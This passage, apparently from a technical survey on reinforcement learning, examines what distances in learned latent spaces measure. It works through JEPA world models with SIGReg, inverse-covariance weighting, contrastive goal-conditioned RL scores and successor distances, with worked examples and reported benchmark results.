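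"Close" here means within the average latent distance between consecutive frames of the demonstrations. If latent distance tracked pixel distance, an arm that moved one pixel per frame in the example above would set the threshold at √40. A state with the puck in the wrong place would then earn the bonus, because its distance is only √32. The agent might explore in the wrong places as a result, but it would receive the reward for completing the task only once the puck was in the right place.

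## Whitened latent spaces and the variance of the training data

In a JEPA such as LeWM, which has no pixel error to set the scale of its latents, SIGReg sets the scale by pushing the latents towards the same variance in every direction. Under some assumptions about the data, this leaves only rotations undetermined, so every training run produces the same distances. But these distances measure errors in standard deviations of the training data, which may not be the units the designer wanted.

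### Recovery up to a rotation

The main proof is in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, by David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero. LeJEPA, the image-learning method from which LeWM takes SIGReg, has no predictor. Its training brings the latents of each positive pair together while SIGReg keeps the overall distribution Gaussian.

The proof assumes a world with hidden variables z, such as the positions of objects, that are independent and each follow a standard Gaussian. An unknown process renders z as an image. The other image in the positive pair shows

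z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values in the two images.

If every latent has variance one, bringing the pairs together means maximising each latent's correlation between the two images. A latent equal to one of the hidden variables has correlation ρ. A latent proportional to z² − 1 has a correlation of only ρ², because

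E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

A latent proportional to z³ − 3z has correlation ρ³. These are the first Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian and add up to any function with finite variance. If a share w₁ of a latent's variance is linear, w₂ quadratic, w₃ cubic and so on, its correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

At ρ = 0.9, a latent that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic reaches a correlation of 0.882, while a fully linear one reaches 0.9. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so the best encoder is a linear function of the hidden variables. Since its latents must be uncorrelated and have variance one, that function can only be a rotation or reflection.

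Klindt and colleagues tested this by using the swirl R(π‖z‖)z as the rendering process. SIGReg alone can't detect the swirl, but training with positive pairs undid it, up to a rotation. With another rendering process and up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear formula applied to the latents explained over 99.9% of the variance in the hidden variables.

A trained network only comes close to the optimum. Suppose its loss is δ above the lowest value possible for its latents' total variance, and their covariance matrix differs from the identity by ε. The mean squared error of the recovery is then at most

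D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.9, an excess loss of 0.018 gives D = 0.1. At ρ = 0.99, the same excess gives D = 0.91, a very weak guarantee when each variable has variance one. When the two images are nearly identical, linear and quadratic latents have almost the same correlation, so their losses are almost equal.

### Speeds and numbers of variables

The proof assumes that every hidden variable has the same correlation ρ between paired images. If some variables change faster than others, the square of a slow variable can have a higher correlation than a fast variable. Suppose a puck's position has correlation 0.99 and an arm's position has 0.95. The square of the puck's position has correlation 0.98, so an encoder with two latents does best by encoding the puck's position and its square and leaving out the arm. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in an experiment.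 Ruling it out requires the fastest variable to lose correlation less than twice as fast as the slowest.

The proof also assumes that the encoder has exactly as many latents as hidden variables. LeWM uses 192 latents for TwoRoom, where the state is two numbers. At most two uncorrelated latents can be linear functions of two numbers. If SIGReg fully succeeded, the other 190 would have to contain nonlinear functions of the dot's position, or something else in the images, and all of them would count towards the distance. In tests with eight hidden variables, encoders with extra latents still allowed a linear readout of the variables, but the variance of the latents was no longer equal in every direction.

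Klindt and colleagues prove that when the assumptions do hold, a planner finds the same plan with the latents as with the hidden variables, provided that rotations don't change its cost function. Squared distance to an encoded goal meets this condition. The planner must also have a correct model of the effects of actions. The theorem doesn't show that a predictor learns these effects, or that the straight-line distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them.

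### Why the variables must be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. The argument takes one variable at a time and treats its motion as continuous. Let p be its density and K the strength of its random motion. The latent φ(z) that keeps its correlation longest satisfies

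K (pφ′)′ / p = −λφ,

where λ is the rate at which the correlation decays. If this latent is linear, it is z itself after centring and scaling, so φ′ = 1 and the equation becomes

K p′/p = −λz.

The solution is p ∝ exp(−λz²/2K), which is a Gaussian.

With other distributions, the slowest latent still keeps the values in order but changes their spacing. For example, suppose a puck wanders at random along a 100 cm rail, turns back at the ends and covers the rail evenly. If training only requires a single latent with variance one, the best latent at position x is √2 cos(πx/100). Moving the puck 10 cm changes this latent by 0.44 between 45 and 55 cm, but by only 0.14 between 5 and 15 cm.

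Now suppose that the latent must have a Gaussian distribution. If it keeps the positions in order, it has to map each percentile of the rail to the same percentile of the Gaussian. The move in the middle then changes the latent by 0.25 and the move near the end changes it by 0.61. The images and positive pairs are the same in both cases, but the middle move changes the latent three times as much as the move near the end with the cosine, and less than half as much with the Gaussian.

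The percentile map also sends the ends of the rail to infinity, which no continuous encoder can do. *LocaLeJEPA* (Tandon, Borgi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a continuous encoder maps a closed and bounded set of images to a bounded set of latents, so pushing those latents towards a Gaussian "tears" the data.

### The Reacher test

Klindt and colleagues tested how much the distribution matters on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained encoders on images from the same renderer but took the joint angles from two sources. One was Gaussian samples paired by the formula for z′. The other was 10,000 recorded episodes from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, where the two images in each positive pair were 1 to 64 frames apart.

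They scored the encoders by R², the share of variance that a linear formula explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit and negative for a fit worse than always guessing the mean. With Gaussian samples and ρ = 0.99, R² was 0.95 both for predicting the angles from the latents and for predicting the latents from the angles. With the recorded episodes, R² for predicting the latents from the angles never exceeded about 0.5.

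That best result came from frames eight steps apart. In the other direction, the same latents predicted the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78. This encoder would therefore do fairly well on a test that only measured whether the angles can be read from the latents. But half of the variation in its latents is not linear in the angles, and a latent-distance reward includes all of that variation.

The recorded episodes broke several assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, they wrapped around, and the joints moved at different speeds. The difference in speed is consistent with some of the results. Over two frames, the slower joint had an autocorrelation of 0.999 and the faster one 0.996, so the faster joint lost correlation more than twice as fast. The latents predicted the slower joint with an R² of 0.73 and the faster one with an R² of 0.01.

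To see how this affects plans, Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines in latent space between 30 random start-goal pairs and retrieved the images nearest to each line. The joint movements in these images were about as short as a straight line between the true angles with the Gaussian encoder, but longer with the other encoder. The researchers recommend collecting pretraining data with something close to a random walk that is equally strong in every direction.

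### Target distributions of the wrong shape

Some variables cannot have a Gaussian distribution. Joint angles repeat after a full turn, and the directions from which a camera can view an object form a sphere. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier and colleagues extend the theory to such spaces. They prove that when directions are spread evenly over a sphere, an encoder whose latents are required to have that same distribution also recovers the directions up to a rotation or reflection. The earlier argument still applies because the three coordinates of a direction are the functions of it that change most slowly. So the Gaussian is the only suitable distribution in flat space, but not in general.

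Nicollier and colleagues trained encoders on three kinds of images: a robot whose position in a plane follows a Gaussian distribution, an object seen from all directions, and an arm with two freely turning joints, whose angles form a torus. They tried three target distributions for the latents with each kind of image. The table shows the R² for predicting the true state from the latents.

| Images | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
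|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a plane | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 in five of ten runs |

In the other five torus runs, R² averaged 0.60, probably because training got stuck. The experimenters used the true states to choose how strongly to enforce each target, which somewhat improved the results for the mismatched targets.

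The Gaussian target had two dimensions, while a viewing direction has three coordinates. The latents were almost perfectly linear in these coordinates (R² = 0.997) but recovered only about two thirds of the coordinates' variance, as expected if the encoder had flattened the sphere onto a plane. A view from the front and its mirror position at the back would then have nearly the same latents, so an agent whose goal is the front view would get almost as much reward at the back.

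Adding latents raised the Gaussian target's R², but it stayed below the matching target's. In a world made of two spheres, with 128 dimensions in total, the matching target reached an R² of 0.967. The Gaussian target reached 0.795 with enough latents for all the coordinates and 0.747 with two fewer.

### Distances in standard deviations

In Klindt and colleagues' world, every hidden variable has a standard deviation of one, which implicitly sets its units. If a puck's position in centimetres has a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, LeJEPA recovers the first coordinate divided by 10 and the second unchanged. The planning guarantee then applies to distances between these rescaled positions.

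A lemma by Kang and colleagues gives the general rule. Let x be the physical state, Σ its covariance matrix in the training data, and A an invertible matrix that maps x to the latent, up to a constant shift. If training gives the latents equal variance s in every direction, then

AΣAᵀ = sI.

Multiplying by A⁻¹ on the left and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ on the right gives Σ = s(AᵀA)⁻¹, and therefore AᵀA = sΣ⁻¹. For an error Δx = x − x_g, where x_g is the goal state, the squared latent distance is

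‖AΔx‖² = Δxᵀ AᵀA Δx = s Δxᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δx.

The latent distance weights errors by the inverse of the state covariance. It has the form of a Mahalanobis distance, but its weights come from the spread of the data, whereas RIG's come from the encoder's noise.

Suppose the recordings move a puck a lot from left to right, with variance 100, but little from front to back, with variance 1. With s = 1, the costs of two misses are

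5 cm to the side: 5²/100 = 0.25

1 cm to the front: 1²/1 = 1.

The planner chooses the miss that is five times larger. It would choose a sideways miss of up to 10 cm over a 1 cm error towards the front. Pixel distance weights objects by how many pixels they change, but here a large object gets no extra weight for its size. An object that hardly moves in the recordings gets a large weight per centimetre, if the encoder represents its position at all.

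Correlations in the data also affect the weights. When an arm pushes a puck, their positions rise and fall together. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The cost of an error a in the arm's position and p in the puck's is then

(a² + p² − 1.8ap) / 0.19.

If the puck is in place and the arm is 1 cm off, the cost is 5.26. If both are 1 cm off in the same direction, the cost is only 1.05, because the recordings contain many states with the arm beside the puck. The planner therefore ranks the second state above the first, even though the puck is in the wrong place.

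The lemma requires an encoder that is linear apart from a constant shift. With a nonlinear encoder, equal variance alone doesn't determine the distances, as the swirl showed. In the world that Klindt and colleagues assume, however, training produces a linear encoder, so the inverse-covariance weighting follows.

### Goals out of reach

This weighting can change which plan is best when the goal cannot be reached. Kang and colleagues prove this for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, using a linear encoder and predictor trained with a prediction error and a SIGReg term.

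With a perfect predictor, the remaining prediction error comes from noise in the dynamics. Training can reduce this error by shrinking the latents in noisy directions, but SIGReg penalizes the shrinking. As the noise approaches zero, so does the error, and shrinking has less of it to remove. SIGReg then determines the geometry, and the encoder's distances approach inverse-covariance weighting. With more noise, the distances would depend on both how much each direction varies and how predictable it is.

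In the theorem, an agent has limited actions, so the states it can reach by the end of its plan form a ball, and the goal lies outside it. The best outcome is the point of the ball closest to the goal, but the latent planner chooses the point with the smallest inverse-covariance distance to the goal. Kang and colleagues construct such a problem for any number of state variables above one, any planning horizon and any training covariance that is not the same in every direction. The planner's regret, which is how much worse its outcome is than the best available, stays above a fixed positive value even as the prediction error goes to zero.

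Suppose the variances are again 100 and 1, the agent can move the puck by at most 1 cm in any direction, and the goal is 2 cm to the right and 2 cm to the front. The best plan is to move the puck diagonally, which leaves it 1.83 cm from the goal. The latent planner instead moves it 1 cm to the front and only 0.02 cm to the right, which leaves it 2.22 cm from the goal.

To test whether the effect needs a linear encoder, Kang and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on a system with two state variables. They designed the system so that the two costs would favour different outcomes, and put the goals beyond the agent's reach. When they reduced the noise by a factor of 30, the error in predicting average outcomes fell substantially, but the normalised regret stayed near 0.16 on average over ten random seeds, close to the 0.1607 that inverse-covariance weighting predicts. Better predictions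 didn't change which outcome the planner preferred.

### Letting training choose the variances

The same paper proposes a modified LeWM called AnisoWM. It learns a separate target variance for each latent, with the average fixed at one and a limit κ on the ratio of the largest to the smallest. At κ = 1 the method is LeWM. The planner still uses Euclidean distance.

Training chooses these variances to reduce the prediction error, so it gives larger ones to directions that are easier to predict relative to their spread. This helps only if those directions deserve more weight in the task. Kang and colleagues solve a case with two state variables whose variances have ratio c, where the task counts errors in both equally. If the wider direction is the more predictable one, the regret in squared distance approaches

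2 ((c − κ)/(c + κ))²

as the noise vanishes. For c = 4, this is 0.72 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 2 and zero at κ = 4. It returns to 0.72 at κ = 16 and rises further beyond that. If the narrower direction is the more predictable one, any κ above 1 makes matters worse, and κ = 2 gives a regret of 1.21.

Kang and colleagues compared the methods on the four tasks from the LeWM paper. The table gives success rates in per cent. The columns for κ = 1 and κ = 2 are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs.

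| Task | κ = 1 (LeWM) | κ = 1.25 | κ = 2 | κ = 4 | κ = 8 | κ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87 | 90 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 94 |
| Reacher | 86 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| PushT | 96 | 94 | 97 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| OGBench-Cube | 74 | 82 | 79 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

At κ = 2, AnisoWM did better than LeWM on every task, though by only about one point on PushT. Loosening the limit further did not steadily improve results, and on Reacher and PushT the single runs at κ = 4 and 8 did worse than LeWM. Each test used 50 pairs of start and goal, so one extra success adds two points, and small differences are weak evidence.

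The agent could reach the goals in these tests, so the regret theorem does not directly explain the gains. A more direct test compared pairs of recorded action sequences by the latents of the images they had actually led to. On TwoRoom, LeWM's distance ordered 56% of the pairs correctly and AnisoWM's ordered 66%, compared with 50% expected by chance. With AnisoWM, the share also rose from 79% to 89% on Reacher and from 56% to 58% on OGBench-Cube, but it barely changed on PushT, going from 65% to 64%.

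A designer who knew how much each kind of error matters could choose the target variances directly, using a formula from Kang and colleagues. The formula requires the covariance of the physical state and a weight for every kind of error, which image-based rewards are meant to spare the designer from specifying. If the designer doesn't specify them, the weight that the reward gives each kind of error depends on the recordings.

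For the puck with variances 100 and 1, suppose we replace half of the recordings with new ones in which it moves as much from front to back as from side to side. The front-to-back variance rises from 1 to 50.5, so a miss of 1 cm to the front now adds 0.02 to the squared latent distance instead of 1. A miss of 5 cm to the side still adds 0.25. The planner now ranks the front miss as closer to the goal instead of the side miss, although the goal image, the loss and the distance formula are the same. The way the robot moves during data collection determines how much an error in each direction counts.

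## What the inner products of contrastive goal-reaching methods estimate

LeWM's latents get their scale from how much each direction varies in the recordings. Contrastive learning can instead use the order of the recorded states. If each positive pair consists of a state and a later state from the same episode, training gives high scores to goals that the agent tends to reach soon. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives what this score estimates. Its method, contrastive RL, chooses actions by the score and needs no separate reward.

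### The optimal score

Contrastive RL trains two encoders. One maps a state and an action to a vector φ(s, a), the other maps a goal to a vector ψ(g), and the score is their inner product:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g).

To build a positive pair, training picks a state and action from the recordings, draws a waiting time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and takes the state that the agent was in t steps later. That later state follows the discounted occupancy

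p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in g after t steps).

A false pair combines the state and action with a later state g from a random part of the data. The distribution of g, p(g), is the average of p(g | s, a) over the states and actions in the recordings.

The simplest loss asks a classifier whether a pair is true or false. The classifier's estimate that it is true is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). With equal numbers of true and false pairs, each combination of s, a and g contributes

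p(g | s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log(1 − σ(f))

to the objective, up to a common factor. The derivative with respect to f is zero when p(g | s, a)(1 − σ) = p(g)σ. Since σ/(1 − σ) = eᶠ, the best score is

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

A score of 0 therefore means g is as likely after this state-action pair as after a random one, and a score of log 2 means it is twice as likely.

Eysenbach and colleagues also show that p(g | s, a) is the expected return when the reward is (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal. For a fixed goal, p(g) is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score has the highest expected return.

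### A chain of three states

Suppose an agent always moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 and then stays there. It has no choice of action, so the score depends only on the state and the goal. Let γ be 0.5, let the waiting time start at zero, and let pairs start equally often from each state. An agent that starts in state 1 is in state 1 at time 0, with weight 0.5, in state 2 at time 1, with weight 0.25, and in state 3 from then on, with the remaining 0.25.

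| Start | Occupancy of 1 | Occupancy of 2 | Occupancy of 3 | Score for goal 1 | Score for goal 2 | Score for goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0 | −0.85 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −∞ | −∞ | 0.54 |
| Average, p(g) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.58 | | | |

For goal 3, the scores rise along the chain, as they should. Comparing scores across goals is harder. State 1 has an occupancy of 0.25 for both goal 2 and goal 3, but it scores 0 for goal 2 and −0.85 for goal 3 because state 3 is more common in the data than state 2. The network's inner products are finite, so it can only give unreachable goals a very low score rather than −∞.

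### Policy, discount and how common the goal is

The occupancy describes the policy that gathered the data. If the recorded agent had stayed in state 1 with probability one half at every step, the scores for goal 3 would be −1.20, −0.11 and 0.59. State 1 scores lower than before, although the shortest route from it to the goal still takes two steps.

Contrastive RL pools recordings in which the agent was pursuing many different goals, so its score estimates how often the average of those policies ends up in g. An action that opens a shortcut gets a low score if the agent rarely took the rest of the shortcut in the recordings. Retraining on new data from the improved policy can correct this. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of retraining approximately improves the policy, but the proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, a perfectly trained score and a filter on the training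 examples. The filter discards examples whose trajectory would have had a very different probability if the agent had been pursuing the state it reached. The main experiments leave the filter out because it sometimes hurt performance.

When arrival times are uncertain, the discount can change which of two states scores higher. Suppose state A leads to the goal in one step half the time and in nine steps otherwise, state B always takes four steps, and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. An arrival after H steps then contributes γᴴ to the occupancy. At γ = 0.5, the occupancy is 0.251 from A and 0.063 from B, so A scores higher. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.952 and 0.961, so B scores higher.

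How common the goal is affects all states equally, so it matters only for comparisons between goals. The agent in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) has to compare goals, because it infers the goal of a single demonstration and then pursues it. Some goals bring a high return on almost any trajectory, so a demonstration that scores well on one of them is weak evidence that the demonstrator wanted it. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which ignores this difference in difficulty, systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator was doing.

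### Linear changes that keep every score

The loss depends on the vectors only through their inner products. For any invertible matrix A, replace φ by Aφ and ψ by A⁻ᵀψ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Then

(Aφ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀψ) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀψ = φᵀψ.

Every score stays the same, so the loss and the agent's choices don't change, but the distances between the vectors can. For example, say the goal's vector is (1, 1) and state-action pairs P and Q have vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows what happens when A stretches one coordinate and shrinks the other.

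| A multiplies the coordinates by | Inner products, P and Q | Euclidean distances, P and Q | Cosines, P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.41 and 1.00 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| ½ and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.12 and 2.50 | 0.97 and 0.24 |
| 2 and ½ | 2 and 1 | 4.03 and 1.58 | 0.24 and 0.97 |

P always has the higher score, but either P or Q can be closer to the goal by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. A designer who trains contrastive RL and then uses −‖φ − ψ‖ as a reward is therefore using a quantity that the training objective does not determine.

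Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to navigate nine connected rooms from images and fitted a linear formula that predicts the length of the shortest path to the goal from φ(s, a). The formula had a lower error with contrastive vectors than with those of a standard goal-reaching method. Because a linear formula can undo any A, this result concerns the information in the vectors and doesn't test the distances between them.

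Scaling every vector to length one removes most of this freedom. If the vectors point in enough different directions, only a rotation or reflection keeps them all at length one. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2φᵀψ, so the closest vector also has the largest inner product. Eysenbach and colleagues report that normalising the vectors hurt performance in their experiments, though several later methods do it.

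### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

The same freedom affects cosine similarity, which people use far outside robotics. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines linear models that recommend items such as films. Such a model takes a matrix X that records which users chose which items, and predicts it as XABᵀ. The rows of XA are vectors for users and the rows of B are vectors for items. Training fits inner products, but practitioners often compare two items by the cosine between their vectors.

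Whether these cosines mean anything depends on the penalty that keeps the weights small. One common choice, λ‖ABᵀ‖², depends only on the product ABᵀ, so multiplying A by a diagonal matrix D and B by D⁻¹ changes neither the penalty nor the predictions. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Another gives quite different similarities.

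The alternative penalty λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) applies to each set of vectors separately, much as weight decay does. It determines the vectors up to a rotation, which preserves cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity, and cite experiments in which models trained with the first penalty predicted new data better. A designer who selects a model by its predictions may therefore choose the one whose cosines are arbitrary.

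They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and trained vectors with 50 coordinates. Three reasonable choices of D produced very different patterns of similarity between the items. They propose either training on the cosine itself or comparing the model's reconstructions of the data instead of the latents. The second remedy resembles measuring distance through a decoder. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or larger problems.

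### An added term that reorders states

Many contrastive methods replace the true-or-false classifier with a softmax, which picks the true partner out of a batch of candidates. In the usual version, InfoNCE, the candidates are goals:

loss = −log [ exp f(s, a, g) / Σ exp f(s, a, g′) ],

where the sum runs over all goals g′ in the batch. Adding any function c(s, a) to the score multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same number, so the loss doesn't change. An encoder can produce such a term by making one coordinate of every goal vector equal to 1 and storing c(s, a) in the matching coordinate of φ.

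In the chain, let c be 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. The scores for goal 3 become 0.15, −0.15 and 0.54, so state 1 ranks above state 2, although state 1 is further from the goal. The loss is unchanged, because the scores for all three goals from state 1 rose by the same amount.

A policy that compares actions in one state is safe if the added term depends only on the state. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that it can depend on the action too, and the highest score may then belong to the wrong action. Other losses restrict the term:

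| Loss | What can be added to the score for free | Can it reorder states for one goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over goals | Any function of state and action | Yes |
| Softmax over states and actions | Any function of the goal | No |
| Sum of the two softmax losses | One constant | No |
| True-or-false classification | Nothing | No |

Eysenbach and colleagues keep the softmax over goals and add a penalty with a weight of 0.01, the squared logarithm of Σ exp f(s, a, g′). The penalty pushes this sum towards the same value for every state and action, which approximately removes c.

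Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, show that one can also estimate the term after training. With the correct score, the average of exp f over goals drawn from p(g) is exactly 1. For state 1 in the chain it is

0.17 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.43 ≈ 1,

and with c = 1 it would be e ≈ 2.72. Dividing exp f by this average removes the added term.

### Scores that are distances

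Several recent methods avoid the matrix A by using a distance as the score:

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, use this score with both softmax losses in JaxGCRL, a fast code library and benchmark for simulated robots. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it with a softmax over states and actions plus a log-sum-exp penalty. In that paper, the designer also specifies which state coordinates form the goal, such as the object's position in manipulation tasks, so the model doesn't have to learn that the object matters more than the arm.

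With both softmax losses, the optimal distance is a constant C minus the log ratio, if the encoders can represent it. In the chain, C must be at least 1.10, because a distance can't be negative. With C = 2, the distances from states 1, 2 and 3 to goal 3 are 2.85, 2.15 and 1.46. An agent already in state 3 is therefore 1.46 from goal 3, whereas an agent in state 1 is 0.90 from goal 1. If a designer counted any distance below 1 as success, an agent could succeed at goal 1 but never at goal 3.

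### Successor distances

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, correct for this by subtracting each score from the goal's score for itself:

d(s, g) = f(g, g) − f(s, g) = log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ].

They call this the successor distance. It no longer depends on how common the goal is, because p(g) cancels. In the chain, the distances to goal 3 are 0.54 + 0.85 = 1.39 from state 1, 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69 from state 2, and 0 from state 3. Each distance is the number of steps to the goal (2, 1 and 0) times log 2. The distance from state 1 to goal 2, which is one step away, is also 0.69.

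Subtracting removes any term that depends only on the goal, but not a term c that depends on the state. If c(1) = 1, for example, state 1 would be at distance 0.39 from goal 3, closer than state 2. Myers and colleagues therefore train with both softmax losses.

The distance counts steps because an agent adds nothing to the occupancy of g until it first arrives. Call the number of steps this takes H. From then on the agent is in the same position as one that started in g, except that everything has an extra discount of γᴴ. Averaging over the possible values of H gives

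p(g | s) = E[γᴴ] p(g | g), and so d(s, g) = −log E[γᴴ].

If H is certain, this is H log(1/γ).

Raw scores with the sign reversed do not obey the triangle inequality. In the chain they would give 0 from state 1 to 2 and 0.15 from 2 to 3, but 0.85 from 1 to 3. Successor distances do obey it, even when moves have random outcomes. An agent can always go from s to a waypoint w and then on to g. If the two legs take H₁ and H₂ steps, then

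E[γ^(H₁ + H₂)] = E[γ^H₁] · E[γ^H₂],

because the second leg doesn't depend on how the agent got to w. For an agent that can choose its actions, Myers and colleagues define d by the policy that makes it smallest. The best policy for reaching g does at least as well as the detour, so taking minus the logarithm gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

An unreliable route counts as longer. In one of their examples, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and from either of them to state 4. At γ = 0.5, state 2 is at distance 1.39 from state 1 because the agent never gets there half the time. State 4 is at the same distance, although the agent always reaches it in two steps. The distance can also depend on direction. In the original chain, it is 0.69 from state 1 to state 2 but infinite from state 2 to state 1. A Euclidean distance between latents from a single encoder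 cannot reproduce this quasimetric, because it is the same in both directions.

The definition uses the best policy, but contrastive training estimates the distance for the policy that gathered the data. If the recorded agent lingers in state 1 as before, the estimated distance to goal 3 is 1.79, equivalent to 2.6 deterministic steps rather than the 2 that the best policy needs.

### Tests of the successor distance

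For a fixed goal, the subtraction changes every action's score by the same amount, so with perfect estimates, contrastive RL and the successor distance would choose the same actions. Any practical gain must come from the network that represents the distance. Myers and colleagues use a network whose output always obeys the triangle inequality, and train it in two ways. The one-step version puts the network inside the contrastive loss, together with a separate term for the goal that they discard after training. The two-step version first trains ordinary contrastive vectors, then fits the network to the differences between their scores.

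The first test of the idea used a simulated navigation task whose recordings contained four kinds of one-way trajectory. Many start and goal pairs never appeared in the same recording, so the agent had to join pieces of different recordings. It reached about 80% of random goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method.

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot learns from recorded data to walk through a maze. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the names of the benchmark's data sets in brackets. Quasimetric RL is an earlier method that learns step counts with the same kind of network.

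| Maze | Successor distance, one-step | Successor distance, two-step | Contrastive RL | Quasimetric RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 90.3 | 97.0 | 79.8 | 76.8 |
| U-shaped (diverse) | 90.3 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| Medium (play) | 78.0 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| Medium (diverse) | 83.0 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Large (play) | 68.0 | 59.2 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Large (diverse) | 74.5 | 63.6 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

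The cleanest comparison is between the two-step version and contrastive RL, because both learn their contrastive vectors in the same way. The two-step version's extra network added roughly 10 to 17 points in the U-shaped and large mazes and nothing in the medium ones. If the network helped mainly by joining recordings into longer routes, we would expect the gain to grow with maze size, but it didn't. All the networks were small, and each figure is the best result during training. The theory also assumes discrete states, but the robot's joint angles are continuous.

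### Later uses

Zheng and colleagues weaken the dependence on the policy that gathered the data. Their method, TD InfoNCE, uses the fact that occupancy satisfies a recursion,

p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) P(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[ p(g | s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. The next action a′ can come from any policy the designer wants to evaluate, even if another policy made the recordings. For the second term, the method takes random states from the data as possible futures and weights each by exp f(s′, a′, g) divided by its average, which also removes the arbitrary c. In small problems with a finite list of states, it needed about 1,500 times less data than ordinary InfoNCE for the same accuracy. On goal-reaching benchmarks, its median improvement over earlier methods was a doubling of the success rate. The proof that it converges to the right occupancy covers only the finite case.

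Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, turn the reward around. Their agent has no goal and earns more when φ(s, a) is *far* from the vector of a state that it later visits. With perfect estimates, the expected reward is

−E[ log p(g | s, a)/p(g) ],

with the average taken over the later states g. It is highest when knowing the current state and action says little about where the agent will be. In the chain, the rewards would be −0.34, −0.27 and −0.54, so state 2 pays best and state 3, whose future is certain, pays worst. One simulated humanoid learned to escape a maze by jumping over the wall.

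The occupancy comes from a store of trajectories collected by many past policies, so a state's reward can change as the store changes. The best distance also varied with the task. Mohamed and colleagues used the sum of absolute coordinate differences for robots and Euclidean distance for Craftax, a survival game. Compared with a method that learns a quasimetric, their simpler score led to more exploration in the humanoid maze and in a related game, about the same amount in a maze for a four-legged robot, and less in a task of moving a cube between bins.

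In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply contrastive RL to a robot model with about 4 billion parameters, trained on 167 billion tokens of robot recordings and other data. The goal is a written instruction, and the inner product is meant to measure how close the robot is to completing it. They say the added term c(s, a) preserves the information about time. This is true when comparing instructions in one situation, but not when judging progress on a single instruction, because c can differ at every step. They also observe that their softmax over instructions mostly trains the model to tell tasks apart.

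Their remedy is a second softmax, over the states and actions in the batch. If a demonstration lasts T steps, its weight at step t is proportional to γ^(T − t). The optimal inner product is then

φ(s, a)ᵀψ(l) = (T − t) log γ + C(l)

for instruction l. The constant C(l) is the same at every step, so the inner product rises by log(1/γ) per step as the task nears completion. The model set new records on several simulated benchmarks and on 14 tasks with real robots, though its training also included direct imitation of the demonstrations.

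The proof assumes a single deterministic expert, so that T − t is always the same in a given state. Human demonstrators, however, work at different speeds. At γ = 0.99, a state that occurs 50 steps before the end of a slow demonstration gets 67% of the weight of the same state 10 steps before the end of a quick one. The score for how close the robot is to finishing therefore depends partly on how fast the demonstrator worked.

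## Latent distance and the number of steps to the goal

A designer can also define closeness by the number of steps an agent needs to reach the goal. Unlike the distances in the last three sections, this number depends on the environment and the actions available to the agent, not on the camera, the encoder or the recordings.

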